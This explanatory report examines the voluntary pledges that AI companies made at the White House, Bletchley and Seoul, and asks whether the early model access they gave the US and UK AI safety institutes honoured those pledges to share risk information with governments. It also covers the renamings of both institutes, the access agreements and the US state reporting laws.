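# Early model access for the US and UK AI safety institutes, and whether it honoured companies' pledges to share risk information

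## The pledges, the institutes and the question

Pre-deployment access is permission for an outside body to use and test an AI model before the public can. Since 2023 several leading AI companies have given it to two government bodies, the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Safety Institute, whose staff look for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The arrangement is voluntary, and neither institute can block a release.

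Early access developed alongside two sets of public promises. At the White House in July 2023, companies pledged to work toward sharing information about AI risks with governments and with one another. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a partly different group of companies made further promises, some of them about openness to governments. Testing by the institutes is the most concrete step that followed. It is harder to tell whether that testing kept the promises, because government testers learn what their own tests happen to reveal, while the pledges were at least partly about what the companies themselves know.

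### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the text of the July commitments, limits the promises about particular models to generative models more powerful overall than the best ones released by then, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who has them can run, alter and inspect the model, so companies guard the weights of unreleased models closely. A tester can work without them by sending questions to a copy running on the company's computers.

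Safeguards are the training and filters that companies add to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. In red-teaming, testers try to get dangerous help from a model or bypass its safeguards, so that the developer learns of weaknesses before someone hostile does. Standards for red-teaming are loose. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a talk about ten months on the staff of the US institute, Reich (2025) complained that each company improvises its own exercises and calls them red-teaming.

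A system card is the document a company publishes with a model to report its abilities, tests and safeguards. It is one of the few places where an outsider can learn that an institute tested a model.

### Who signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first companies to make the pledges, when President Biden convened them on 21 July 2023 (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Eight more joined on 12 September, including the software firms Adobe and Salesforce, the chipmaker Nvidia and the model developer Cohere (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions*, 2024).

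The Seoul promises, formally the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, also started with sixteen companies, but only nine of them had signed at the White House. The British and South Korean governments, which hosted the summit, wanted a wider spread of companies. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates among the signatories. On 7 February 2025 the UK government added names to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and MLex (2025) identified the newcomers as Nvidia, Magic AI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI.

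| Commitments signed | Companies |
|---|---|
| White House and Seoul | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI |
| White House only | Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability |
| Seoul only | 01.AI, G42, Magic, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu.ai |

So nobody can fault xAI for breaking the White House pledge, or Apple for breaking the Seoul one.

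Signing was also a poor predictor of what a company did next. The central promise at Seoul was to publish a safety framework, a company's written plan for measuring severe risks and deciding when they are too great to accept. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reported in an early version of its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* that twelve of the twenty signatories had published one (xAI's was a draft), six had published nothing, and IBM and Samsung had published other kinds of documents.

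### The two institutes

Both institutes date from the week of the first global AI Safety Summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which officials had spent four months building, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* (2023).

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out the UK institute's mission, which was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. The institute would test advanced systems, do research, and set up channels through which companies, governments and others could exchange information "on a voluntary basis". It would not regulate, certify any system as safe, or take responsibility for decisions to release one. Two of the reasons ministers gave for wanting the institute bear directly on the pledges.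 Companies did most of the testing of advanced models themselves, and no outsider could verify the results. Developers also lacked clear channels for telling the government what they knew.

On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". This was not quite right, because ministers had said in 2023 that the institute would test for biased outputs, and the 2025 announcement ruled out a focus on bias. But the change made little difference to the kind of risk information covered by the pledges. The institute would still focus mainly on weapons and cyberattacks, and a new team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on criminal misuse.

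The American institute had a weaker start. Vice President Kamala Harris announced it in a speech in London on 1 November 2023. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards. Congress did not authorise or fund it. Reich, who joined in April 2024 as roughly the fifth hire, recalled that the department paid for it with "couch change" left over in its budget. Stanford University lent him to the government at no cost, which he counted as one of his main qualifications for the post. Reich said staff were "always at pains" to deny that they were certifying models as safe. They ran a narrow range of tests on a few risks and passed what they learned to people who might make policy.

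On 3 June 2025 the Trump administration turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. The center would be industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. It would make voluntary agreements with developers, test for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and assess foreign AI systems. It would also resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. The institute's testing had concentrated on national security from the beginning, and it changed much less than the tone did.

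The administration hired a director for the center in April 2026 and fired that person within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's own director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In June, the House science committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the center into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, 2026, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*).

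By November 2026 the center had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. Other agencies were changing their vocabulary too. *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a NASA explainer revised in November 2026, attributes its new wording to an executive order of 29 September.

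*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that the center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The center still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the AP that the administration had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared political interference with the center's findings. Others thought closeness to the president might bring it prominence and perhaps money.

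### Main events, June 2023 to December 2026

- **12 June 2023:** The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announces that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic will give the UK early or priority access to models for safety research.
- **21 July 2023:** Seven companies make the White House commitments.
- **12 September 2023:** Eight more companies join them.
- **1–2 November 2023:** Harris announces the US institute, and Sunak launches the UK institute.
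- **Early 2024:** The UK AI Safety Institute reports that it has begun testing models before release.
- **21 May 2024:** Sixteen companies make the Seoul commitments.
- **26 July 2024:** Apple joins the White House commitments.
- **August 2024:** OpenAI and Anthropic sign access agreements with the US institute, as EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* records.
- **November 2024:** The two institutes publish a joint pre-deployment test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which NIST lists among its news.
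- **7 February 2025:** Four more companies join the Seoul commitments.
- **14 February 2025:** The UK institute becomes the AI Security Institute.
- **3 June 2025:** The US institute becomes CAISI.
- **June 2026:** A House committee advances the bill to put CAISI into law.
- **July 2026:** CAISI's director resigns.
- **August 2026:** Members of Congress ask why CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems.
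- **September 2026:** Trump asks leading AI companies to police themselves under a new voluntary safety pact.
- **November 2026:** The Associated Press reports on the center under its new name, CAISSI.

### Three tests of "honoured"

A company can keep a promise in more than one sense, and for these promises the senses come apart.

One test is whether the company did what the text of its pledge literally committed it to do. This is the easiest test to apply and the easiest to pass, since voluntary commitments tend to use soft verbs such as "work toward".

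Another is the stated meaning, by which a company honoured its pledge if it did what officials and companies said at the time that the pledge meant. That can be more than the text required. In their July 2023 summary, White House officials dropped "work toward" and wrote that the companies "commit to sharing information across the industry and with governments". A company that let officials describe its promise that way, and took credit for it, has little reason to object if others judge it by that description.

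Later statements deserve less weight. In March 2025 Reich recalled that in 2023 the companies had agreed to let the government test their newest models before deployment. In the July 2023 text, the companies promised outside red-teaming but not access for a government body, and the US institute did not yet exist. Reich also said that he had no direct insight into those negotiations. There may have been a private understanding, but it is at least as likely that the 2024 agreements had influenced his memory of 2023.

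Companies can also be judged against the pledges' purpose, which was to keep governments informed of risks. This test depends on what officials knew and whether they knew it early enough to act. British ministers had this aim in mind when they wrote of minimising surprise. At Seoul, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield welcomed the commitments because, she said, government leaders "lack visibility" into the risks of frontier models. But a purpose can be stretched to cover things nobody promised, and a company could then be condemned for breaking a pledge it never made. If a company fails only this test, that is better evidence that the pledge was too weak than that the company broke its word.

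An invented case shows how the results can differ. Larkfield, an AI company, signs the White House commitments, joins an industry forum, adopts its red-teaming standards, and sends staff to discuss good practice with officials twice a year. In March its researchers discover that an unreleased model can break into a water utility's control software without human help. They tell nobody outside the company. Larkfield keeps using the model internally while it spends six months on safeguards, then releases it.

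Larkfield can reasonably argue that it kept the letter of its pledge, because it promised to join a forum and work toward sharing, and it can point to both. It failed the pledge's purpose, because for six months no government knew of a danger to its own water supply. Whether it honoured the pledge's stated meaning is arguable. Officials had spoken of sharing best practices, which Larkfield did, but also of sharing information on managing AI risks, and Larkfield withheld the most important information it had. If it had ignored the forum but phoned the government the morning after the discovery, it would have served the pledge's purpose while breaking its letter.

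Even with pre-deployment access, the government might not have learned about the water utility. If Larkfield had given an institute access to the finished model two weeks before release, the testers could have spent that time on questions about biology, and the government would still have known nothing about the utility.

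## What the pledges promised to tell governments

In their written pledges at the White House and Seoul, companies promised to share information, though in softer terms than the publicity suggested. They did not promise to give any government a model before release. The belief that they owed governments early access rests mostly on speeches by British ministers and on a statement from the Bletchley summit, which officials described in stronger terms than they had used in drafting it.

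### The White House text

The title of the White House pledge is much broader than its body. In the title, companies undertake to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" on three subjects. The first is trust and safety risks, the industry's term for abuses of an online service such as fraud or harassment. The second is dangerous or emergent capabilities, which include abilities that a model's developers did not plan. The third is attempts to circumvent safeguards, which a company mostly discovers by watching its users after release.

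The only definite act in the White House text is to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing and adopting shared standards, although the title suggests that companies would regularly warn governments. The forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information about new capabilities and threats, and it can set up technical working groups, but it does not have to do either. Governments appear only in the last sentence, where the companies say they will "engage closely" with them, and with civil society and academics, "as appropriate". Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, five days after the White House announcement, which fulfilled the only commitment that an outsider could check.

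The pledge names no government office to receive information, sets no deadline, and describes no discovery that a company would have to report. The commitment on AI-generated pictures and sound is more precise. It specifies that a watermark should identify the service or model that produced the content, but need not identify the user.

The neighbouring commitments do not fill the gap. The companies promised red-teaming by "independent domain experts", which could mean a government institute or a hired consultant. They also promised public reports on new models, covering tests for dangerous capabilities "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose", so the drafters expected some findings to be too dangerous to publish. A government would most want those findings, but no clause commits the companies to giving them to one. The companies also promised to limit access to model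 weights to people "whose job function requires it", which makes it hard to read the same document as requiring them to hand weights to officials.

The commitments that mention particular models cover only models stronger than the best ones of July 2023, but the information-sharing pledge doesn't mention any. On a plain reading, it therefore also covers what companies know about products already in use.

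### The Seoul text

The Seoul signatories said more about governments. In the preamble to the UK government's text, they affirm a list of "current best practices", which are the eight White House commitments, abbreviated and in the same order. The drafters shortened the second to "work toward information sharing", leaving out what companies would share, with whom and in what forum. xAI, Mistral AI and the others that signed only at Seoul adopted just those four words of the White House pledge.

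Under paragraph I of the newer, numbered pledges, companies assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. They should also consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", which could come from their home governments or "other bodies their governments deem appropriate". This covers information passing from governments to companies, and does not require companies to give governments access to their models. A company that never gives officials access has no government results to consider, so it does not break the pledge.

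Paragraph VII comes closest to a duty to inform. The companies "will" be open with the public about how they carry out paragraphs I to VI, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. When they cannot publish more detailed information, they "should still share" it with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate". The White House text had not specified who should receive findings that were too dangerous to publish. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* interpreted the paragraph at the time as an expectation that companies would tell governments what they kept from the public.

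Being open about "implementation" more plausibly means reporting results as well as describing procedures, though a cautious lawyer could argue that describing procedures is enough. Paragraphs I to VI include assessing a model's risks and checking whether it has crossed the company's own danger thresholds, and a description of procedures is seldom too dangerous to publish. On this wider reading, Larkfield, the invented company whose unreleased model could break into a water utility, should have told its home government if it had signed at Seoul. It could still have waited until the sixth month, because Paragraph VII has no deadline, the drafters switched from "will" to "should" for sharing with governments, and the company decides what is "appropriate".

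In paragraph VIII, companies pledge to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders take part in assessing the risks of their models, judging their safety frameworks and checking that the companies follow them. A company could fully meet this pledge by saying that no government takes part. The pledge is still useful because that answer would be on the record, and a company that hints at government testing has to explain what the testing consisted of.

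### Whose government?

In the Seoul text, a company's home government is the government of the country where it has its headquarters. That country is the United States for Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI; France for Mistral AI; South Korea for Naver and Samsung; and China for Zhipu.ai.

None of the twenty signatories has its headquarters in Britain, although the British government helped to secure the commitments and publishes them. Google DeepMind has its head office in London, but it belongs to an American company, and the text lists the signatory as Google.

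An American company that lets the UK institute test a model has not thereby shared anything with its home government. It can fairly say that it has shared with a "trusted actor", because the drafters left that category open. But home governments are the only trusted actors that paragraph VII names.

A defender of the company might reply that paragraph I lets governments approve other bodies, and that the US government clearly approved of the UK institute, since the American institute tested models alongside it. That argument works for evaluations, the subject of paragraph I. It is harder to apply to paragraph VII, where "appointed body" most naturally means one that the home government has chosen to receive information on its behalf. British officials could also pass their findings to the US government, but it would then be getting the information from Britain rather than from the company.

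The definition also protects American companies. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK institute in September 2026. That refusal alone would not break paragraph VII if Anthropic was keeping the US government informed.

Taken literally, paragraph VII also means that Zhipu.ai and the other Chinese signatories should share risk information with the Chinese government, and American companies with the US government. Nothing in it gives any one government risk information from all the frontier AI companies.

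### The promise of access

Britain's claim to early access is older than either pledge. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street in May 2023 and got each of them to agree to let a British task force test their latest models before release.

The public wording was weaker. In his *PM London Tech Week speech* on 12 June, Sunak (2023) said that the three companies had committed to give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". "Early" could mean a month or a day before release. "Priority" is looser still, since a company could meet it by giving officials generous use of a model that the public already had.

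TIME found that officials had negotiated the phrase with the three companies but had not settled the technical details of the June 2023 promise, and that a small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what it meant. Engadget's *Google, OpenAI will share AI models with the UK government* also noted that it was unclear what the companies would share. When the government later asked for model weights, the companies treated the request as out of the question, and officials dropped it.

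#### What happened at Bletchley

On 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley summit, Sunak chaired a session where "like-minded" governments and leading AI companies discussed testing. China took part in the rest of the summit but not in that session. The session produced a chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

In the statement, the participants recognise the importance of governments and developers testing the next generation of models together. Developers have a responsibility to "devise and conduct safety testing". Governments recognise "their increasing role" in seeing that outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries". The tests should take place before and after deployment. The governments plan to share the outcomes, where it is safe, with other countries where the model will be used. All the participants express a "shared ambition"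 to put this into practice together.

No company agrees in the statement to give anyone a model. Its division of responsibility also resembles the one adopted at Seoul six months later. The government of the country where a model is developed is mainly responsible for seeing that it is tested, and for most frontier models that country is the United States. Countries where people only use a model keep their existing responsibilities for protecting their citizens, which is the only basis the statement gives Britain for testing an American model.

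Within hours, officials were describing the outcome in firmer terms than the statement used. The UK government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, called it "a ground-breaking plan". In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) called it "a landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before release. He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models", which the statement does not mention.

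A week later, the technology department told the UK Parliament in its *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that the companies had agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models, which is a fair paraphrase of the statement. In the next paragraph, ministers welcomed "commitments" from the companies to work with the UK institute "to allow for pre-deployment testing". The statement contains no such promise of access to a named body.

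Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November that nine companies had agreed to work with governments on testing their next models, before release, for the most extreme risks (*Oral evidence*, 2023). Dawn Butler, an MP on the committee, asked whether they had agreed to give full access. Clifford said she would see in the statement that "they agree to provide access consistent with pre-deployment testing", but the statement does not include this. He also said of the deal, "In theory, they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow," though he believed that the companies had entered into it in good faith.

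#### Did the companies promise?

The evidence that the companies agreed to pre-deployment testing is stronger than the published statement alone suggests. Clifford had helped to run the summit and was speaking six days after it. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, told the same committee that the companies "voluntarily signed up" to allow such testing (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 13 December 2023). The UK institute (AISI) also took the agreement for granted, later writing of "the testing agreement at Bletchley". If there was no such agreement, people with first-hand knowledge must have misunderstood or misdescribed the same conversation in the same way.

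The companies also did not dispute the government's account on the day. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic supplied warm quotations for the press release announcing the plan. If they thought the government was overstating it, they could easily have used more careful words.

Hassabis called for a collective effort to develop safety tests, and Amodei looked forward to "partnering closely" with the institute, but neither mentioned giving it a model before release. Their remarks are consistent with a private promise that nobody wanted to spell out, but equally consistent with the two executives having agreed to a principle and being polite to their host.

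The British accounts also disagree about which companies had made pledges. Sunak named three in June, and Clifford counted nine in November. *Safety first?* (2024), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, named four (Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic) and said they had committed before the summit. Some contemporary reports described a more limited agreement than ministers did. The Inquirer's *At UK's AI Summit developers and govts agree on testing* reported agreement on "the principle" that models should be rigorously assessed before and after deployment. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) reported that it was unclear whether the deal was voluntary or binding.

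More damagingly, Clifford told the MPs that the access agreements, which he called "hugely complex", were still being negotiated with the three companies from June. More than a year later, in January 2025, the government was still working to secure such agreements with developers, according to the law firm Wiggin. If Bletchley had settled the terms of access, much less would have been left to negotiate.

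The question became pressing in May 2024, after reports that some companies had not let the UK institute test new models before release. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused. Rowe's *MPs on AI* summarises the committee's view that a refusal would breach the agreement reached at the summit. Computer Weekly quotes the committee as calling the reports a concern "if true", but the committee was less cautious about the agreement, relying on ministers' word that it existed.

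On balance, the June promise was a real commitment. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic negotiated its wording and let a prime minister announce it. Any of the three would have broken it by refusing Britain all special access, but could have kept it without showing officials any model before release. At Bletchley, a larger group of companies publicly accepted that governments should have a part in testing, and some of them probably gave private assurances that went further. No published document records those assurances, so nobody outside the room can show that a company "contravened the Bletchley agreement" by releasing a particular model untested.

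#### The American version

The evidence that companies made an unwritten promise to the US government is weaker. It rests largely on Reich's second-hand recollection that the companies agreed to early access in 2023. Reich supposed that the talks had been easy because the companies stood to gain. If a government body ran tests, a company could say it was not judging its own models, and it might be better protected from liability if something went wrong.

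That is a good explanation of why companies might agree to testing, and it fits their later behaviour, but it isn't evidence that they agreed in the summer of 2023. The British announcement makes the omission from the July White House pledge harder to dismiss. Three of the seven companies that made the pledge had accepted the phrase "early or priority access" only weeks earlier, so suitable wording was available, but the pledge did not include it.

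### Until regulation comes into force

The companies intend the White House commitments to remain in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into ...". The change of administration in January 2025 did not release any company, because that condition does not depend on who is president. In March 2025, Reich said that, to the best of his knowledge, no company had left the framework. The safety pact that President Trump asked companies to accept in September 2026 would not end the commitments either if it is voluntary, because it would not be regulation.

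The Seoul commitments have no such clause. They allow companies to change their approach as the science develops, if they explain the change publicly. In February 2025 British ministers said they would place binding requirements on the few companies developing the most powerful systems, through a law that would build on the Seoul commitments, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary business.

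#### The federal reports of 2024

The United States had a compulsory version of these pledges for about a year. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that in late January 2024 the administration began implementing a requirement that developers of major AI systems give the Commerce Department vital information, including safety test results. The companies had settled on categories of tests but did not yet have to meet a common standard.

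These reports matched the title of the White House pledge more closely than anything the companies had promised in its text. The order named a recipient, the department that also housed the US institute, and required companies to tell it what they had already found. If Larkfield's model was large enough, the duty to hand over the results of its own cyber tests should have revealed the danger. The order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold above the largest models then on the market.

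Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the legal basis for the reports. The Commerce Department had proposed in September 2024 to make them quarterly but had not finished the rule. After the revocation, companies again mostly decided for themselves what to tell the federal government about their own tests.

While the order was in force, it probably did not end the White House pledge under the pledge's clause about regulation. It covered the results of tests on very large models, but not the exchange of information between companies or most users' attempts to get round safeguards. Even if a company had treated its pledge as suspended, the natural reading is that the pledge should have resumed when the order was revoked in January 2025.

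#### The state laws

California filled part of the gap with SB 53, in force since January 2026. It requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to alert an authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish their safety frameworks.

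A less noticed duty matters more for the purpose of the pledges. Large developers must send the same state emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. This duty covers models that have not been released to the public. Larkfield's finding would not in itself count as a critical safety incident, because the definition mainly covers harm or loss of control, not a dangerous ability that nobody has used. But Larkfield was using the model internally, so if it was a large enough developer and assessed the danger as catastrophic, it should have sent California a summary within about three months. No company had promised the federal government anything so definite. However, the state office is not a national security agency, and a summary can leave out a great deal.

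New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers above the same revenue threshold to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and is broadly similar. From 2028 it will also require annual independent audits of large developers, which no other state had required, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

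The White House information-sharing pledge still stands in December 2026, because the state laws do not cover "substantially the same issues" and so do not replace it. Those laws concern incidents and catastrophic risks. The pledge also covers ordinary abuse, surprising abilities that fall short of catastrophe, and failed attempts to defeat safeguards, and it applies to sharing among companies as well as with governments. A company could argue with some force that its White House commitment to public reporting has lapsed, since the states now require such reporting in detail.

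| Text | Who shares | What | With whom | When | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 announcement | Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic | "Early or priority access" to models | UK government | "Early", with no definition | Terms left to negotiation |
| White House pledge, July 2023 | Signatory companies | Trust and safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, attempts to circumvent safeguards | Companies and governments | No deadline | Companies only "work toward" sharing; the one definite act is to set up or join a forum |
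| Bletchley statement, November 2023 | Governments | Outcomes of their evaluations | Countries where the model will be in use | No deadline | Only where sharing is safe, secure and appropriate; no company promises access |
| Seoul preamble, May 2024 | Signatory companies | Unspecified "information" | Unspecified | No deadline | Companies only "work toward" sharing |
| Seoul paragraph I | Home governments and other evaluators | Results of outside evaluations | The company assessing its model | During risk assessment | "As appropriate"; no duty to let a government test |
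| Seoul paragraph VII | Signatory companies | Details of risk assessments and safeguards that they cannot publish | Trusted actors, including the home government or appointed body | No deadline | "Should", and "as appropriate" |
| Seoul paragraph VIII | Signatory companies | How outsiders take part in assessing risk | No recipient named | No deadline | "If at all" |
| Defense Production Act reports | Developers of the largest models | Safety test results and other vital information | US Commerce Department | January 2024 to January 2025 | Models above a computing threshold |
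| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents; from large developers, also summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | California Office of Emergency Services | Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent; summaries about every three months | Smaller developers need not send summaries |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Critical safety incidents | New York State | Within 72 hours, from January 2027 | Smaller developers exempt |
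| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Broadly as in California and New York, plus independent audits | Illinois authorities and the public | From January 2027; audits from 2028 | Audits cover large developers only |

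## How the access agreements came about and what they say

### The shortfall of spring 2024

Six months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had let the UK institute test a model before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available model, without giving the institute access first. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, retold the story in its newsletter and called it a strong sign that companies should not be trusted to keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests.

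The institute itself gave a more positive account. In its third progress report, of 5 February 2024, AISI announced that it had begun testing advanced systems before deployment. In May its chair, Ian Hogarth, wrote in the UK AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that staff had tested one frontier model before its release, and that the leading companies had shown "real engagement" since Bletchley.

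These accounts don't conflict, because Hogarth mentioned only one model, and if it came from Google DeepMind, both his statement and Politico's would be true. "Real engagement" could mean that companies were handing over models or that they were still discussing terms. The first test results the institute published, also in May, came from models that were already public. By then it had probably tested one or a few unreleased models, from a minority of the companies that ministers counted as partners.

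The companies gave several reasons for holding back. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". This was partly fair, because Britain was asking companies to trust a very new team with unreleased products. The British technology department had employed one AI researcher in June 2023, and the institute had little more than 30 technical staff a year later. But Anthropic soon overcame the difficulty and let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024.

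A Meta spokesperson argued that Meta was an American company and should have to comply only with American regulations. But Britain was asking for voluntary cooperation rather than regulatory compliance, and Hogarth counted Meta among the companies that had agreed at Bletchley to collaborate on safety evaluations. Still, Meta's position had some basis in the documents. In the Bletchley statement, governments had taken on the evaluation of models developed in their own countries, and within weeks of Meta's objection the Seoul drafters named a company's home government as a recipient of information the company could not publish.

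People at other companies worried that testing would expose trade secrets or delay releases. A written agreement can reduce both risks by setting confidentiality rules and a timetable.

After a reader doubted that the companies had promised access at all, the newsletter amended its article and conceded that the companies had not broken any specific written commitment.

### The American institute asks for access

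The US institute was further behind. On 31 July 2024 its director, Elizabeth Kelly, said at CSIS, a Washington think tank, that she was looking forward to starting pre-deployment tests "in the months ahead" (CSIS, *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, 2024, transcript). She said that "all of the leading frontier model developers" had committed to work with the institute on them. When the host asked whether the companies had requested independent government testing, Kelly replied that it was part of their White House commitments and of commitments connected with the G7, a group of rich democracies.

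Kelly's remark strengthens the case that officials and companies understood the White House pledges to include government testing, although the text does not mention it. Kelly was a better witness than Reich, who later gave a similar account, because she had come to the institute from the White House, where she was one of the main people behind Biden's executive order on AI. She also spoke before any company had signed an access agreement, so the agreements cannot have influenced her memory of the pledge.

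However, Kelly was about to sign agreements with two of the companies, and it helped her to say that the industry had already promised access. Her "all" also proved optimistic, since only OpenAI and Anthropic signed that summer. Google DeepMind and Microsoft had both made the White House pledge too, but NIST did not announce agreements with them for nearly two more years.

### The agreements of August 2024

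The US institute announced the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company signed its own memorandum of understanding, which "establishes the framework" for the institute to receive major new models "prior to and following their public release". The institute and the companies would jointly research how to evaluate the models' abilities and safety risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute also planned to work closely with the UK institute to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

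NIST announced a framework for receiving access, which is less than a promise of access to every model. It did not define a "major" model, give a minimum time for testing, or explain what would happen if testers found something alarming. It also did not mention any duty on the companies to report what their own tests had found. The only sharing of findings it described was the institute's feedback to the companies.

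NIST described the evaluations planned under the agreements as "building on" Biden's executive order and the voluntary commitments that AI developers had made to his administration. This supports the view that access was a way of carrying out the White House commitments, although a company can build on a commitment without fulfilling all of it.

Press reports added little about the terms, and sometimes made them sound firmer. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* says the institute "will" receive access and omits the word "framework". It includes a new statement from Clark, who said the institute's wide expertise would help Anthropic test its models rigorously before widespread deployment and find and reduce risks. It also notes that the UK institute had shared its results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the US institute under an agreement between the two.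 The US institute had therefore received some information about an unreleased Anthropic model before it had any announced agreement with Anthropic.

Reich, who was on the staff at the time, described the agreements as detailed. They governed how the institute would get access to a model and under what circumstances information about the tests would be shared. NIST's announcement did not mention rules on sharing. Such rules could matter a great deal to the pledges' purpose, since they might help findings reach the rest of the government or confine them to a small group of testers.

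### What a memorandum binds a company to

A memorandum of understanding records what two parties intend to do together. It is usually not legally binding, but some memoranda include binding clauses, often only on confidentiality. Without the text of the August agreements, outsiders cannot rule out such a clause.

The access agreements are very unlikely to require a company to hand over its models. Kelly had stressed a month earlier that the institute was not a regulator. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, reported that no AI company was legally required to listen to the center.

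If OpenAI released a major model without showing it to the institute, officials could complain, stop collaborating or make the refusal public, as far as any confidentiality clause allowed. They would have no obvious way to fine OpenAI or stop the release. The institute also seems free to decline to test a model that a company offers, or to finish testing after the release date, since nothing in NIST's announcement requires otherwise.

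The memoranda are therefore more specific than the White House pledge, but not clearly more enforceable. They name the body that receives access, which the pledge did not, and they cover access to particular models before release. A company that signed one and then withheld its main new model would find it harder to argue that it had kept its word.

### Britain's separate arrangements

The UK institute did not announce comparable agreements in 2024. Its claim to access rested on the June 2023 announcement about Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, on what was said at Bletchley, and on whatever it had negotiated with each company since. There appears to be no public, signed agreement that sets out when the institute receives a company's models before release.

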